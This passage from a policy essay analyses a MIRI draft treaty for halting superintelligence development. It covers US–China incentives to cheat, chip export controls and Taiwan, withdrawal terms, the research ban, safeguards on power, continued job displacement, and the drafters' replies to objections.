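If neither government can reliably punish the other, each must have its own reasons to keep the agreement. Suppose a government assigns a value of 100 to being the only one with a safe superintelligence, 0 to keeping the agreement and minus 1,000 to human extinction. If it expects to get away with cheating, it will cheat when it thinks the chance of extinction is below about 9 per cent and keep the agreement when it thinks the chance is higher.

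The agreement would thus work only between governments that share the drafters' fears, because they would comply without being forced to. In a 2023 survey that the drafters cite, 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most gave a lower figure, so a president who accepted the typical researcher's estimate might still cheat.

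Other countries have a more practical reason to join, because only members may own large clusters of AI chips. But the two governments on the Executive Council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties. France or India might demand a seat on the Council, which the draft allows. Proactive Council decisions "require consensus among members", however, so every new member would also have a veto.

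The draft does not yet pass the membership test, because neither the United States nor China has accepted binding limits. If each publicly promised to stop if the other did, and let inspectors verify it, that would be good evidence that the draft could pass.

### Outsiders and members that leave

Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. Unlike present American export controls, it lets those states get the chips by joining and accepting inspection. Nonmembers could also rent monitored chips in member countries, so they would have less reason to build their own.

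Control of the chip supply depends on Taiwan's factories, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it and let inspectors in. It already does something similar for its nuclear sites, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If Taiwan cooperated, the draft would contain outsiders well as long as its members controlled the supply of chips. An advanced chip factory outside the coalition would be the clearest sign that they had lost that control.

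A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines before leaving. This would reassure the others if a state left because it was tired of inspections, but a state that left to build a superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

### Keeping pace by stopping research

The drafters would rather stop algorithms from improving than keep tightening the limits. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling about threefold a year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

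If some research continued despite the ban, the technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately. Such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", after which the Council has to approve them. This is far quicker than amending most laws, but either government could let the stricter limit lapse.

The technical body would also test models trained below the cap to see whether they were still improving. If they improved at close to the old rate, the ban on research would have failed, and quick changes to the limits would not keep the agreement effective for long. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the original limits. The drafters had allowed for one or two years of progress before the agreement took effect, so those limits may soon be too high.

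### Checks on power

The technical body would have no army or intelligence service. The Council's members would fund it, and the Council could dismiss its director. Inspectors could make at most 20 surprise visits a year to any one country. These are good safeguards against a new world authority, but they leave the power with two governments. If the arrangement lasted, it would resemble one kind of singleton Bostrom describes, a stable alliance of leading powers.

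The technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC", so both governments would see every other member's chip register. The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities but doesn't explain how the body could do this while passing on everything it receives. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre would be taking a great risk. The draft also provides no independent court where a company, researcher or smaller state could challenge a decision.

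So the draft restrains its officials but not the two governments that control them. It would need a court whose judges neither government could remove, and a reporting channel that neither could read.

### The displacement that would continue

Even if every state obeyed it, the agreement would prevent only some competitive displacement. Like any limit on training, it would let firms keep replacing staff with existing models. Firms could still undercut more careful competitors by using those models with less human oversight. The draft expressly permits research on industrial automation.

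A halt would help against mass unemployment only by keeping better models from making it worse, though the drafters describe a halt as an effective tool against the problem. MIRI later acknowledged that someone worried about jobs might set the limits low enough to prevent any improvement on existing models, because even small improvements could have a big effect. The drafters themselves aim to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI.

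Another clause might help workers more than the training cap. The Council may limit yearly production of AI chips to the number needed for replacing old ones and for modest expansion. The drafters included this to stop a state from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement, but it would also limit the number of digital agents, as any cap on chips would.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

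The drafters concede that governments don't have the political will for such an agreement. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies until a crisis or a shift in public opinion changes it. The paper also sets out six stages by which states could work up to the full agreement:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and each begins tracking its own chips.
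2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and try out inspection methods.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. States put the solutions into practice and allow it.

The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Announcing training runs in advance would be a much bigger step, because each country would be telling its rival what it was building.

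A related objection is that inspectors can't see enough. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI. For now, the draft would deal with this by keeping inspectors inside the data centres and switching off any chips they cannot check.

Even some people who want AI development to slow down criticize the ban on research. Some would rather let developers build somewhat stronger models under close supervision, because these could help researchers learn how to make AI safe. They also worry that the longer a halt lasts, the more likely some country is to abandon it.

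The drafters answer that early models may not be able to solve the problem, and that models that could solve it may be too dangerous to trust. They would allow exceptions for safety evaluations and leave most medical and scientific uses of AI alone. This dispute is largely about whether a model can be useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. If it can, a complete halt gives up valuable help. But the only sure way to find out is to build the model, which is the risk the drafters want to avoid.

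One concern about Article XII is that it would make war more likely. The drafters reply that states would act against a mortal threat regardless of any treaty, and that clear rules at least limit when and how they do so. Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against a common danger. The comparison fits action against an outsider better than a strike by one leading member on the other. If missiles hit a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, a promise not to retaliate would do little to restrain the country that was hit.

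The drafters answer the charge that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live with the monitoring for decades and get much less protection in return.

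Others may think the draft too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips. A state that expelled the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 11.7 days. The drafters acknowledge that if states dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against dismantling because it would deprive everyone of the AI they already use, and they are optimistic that good monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.
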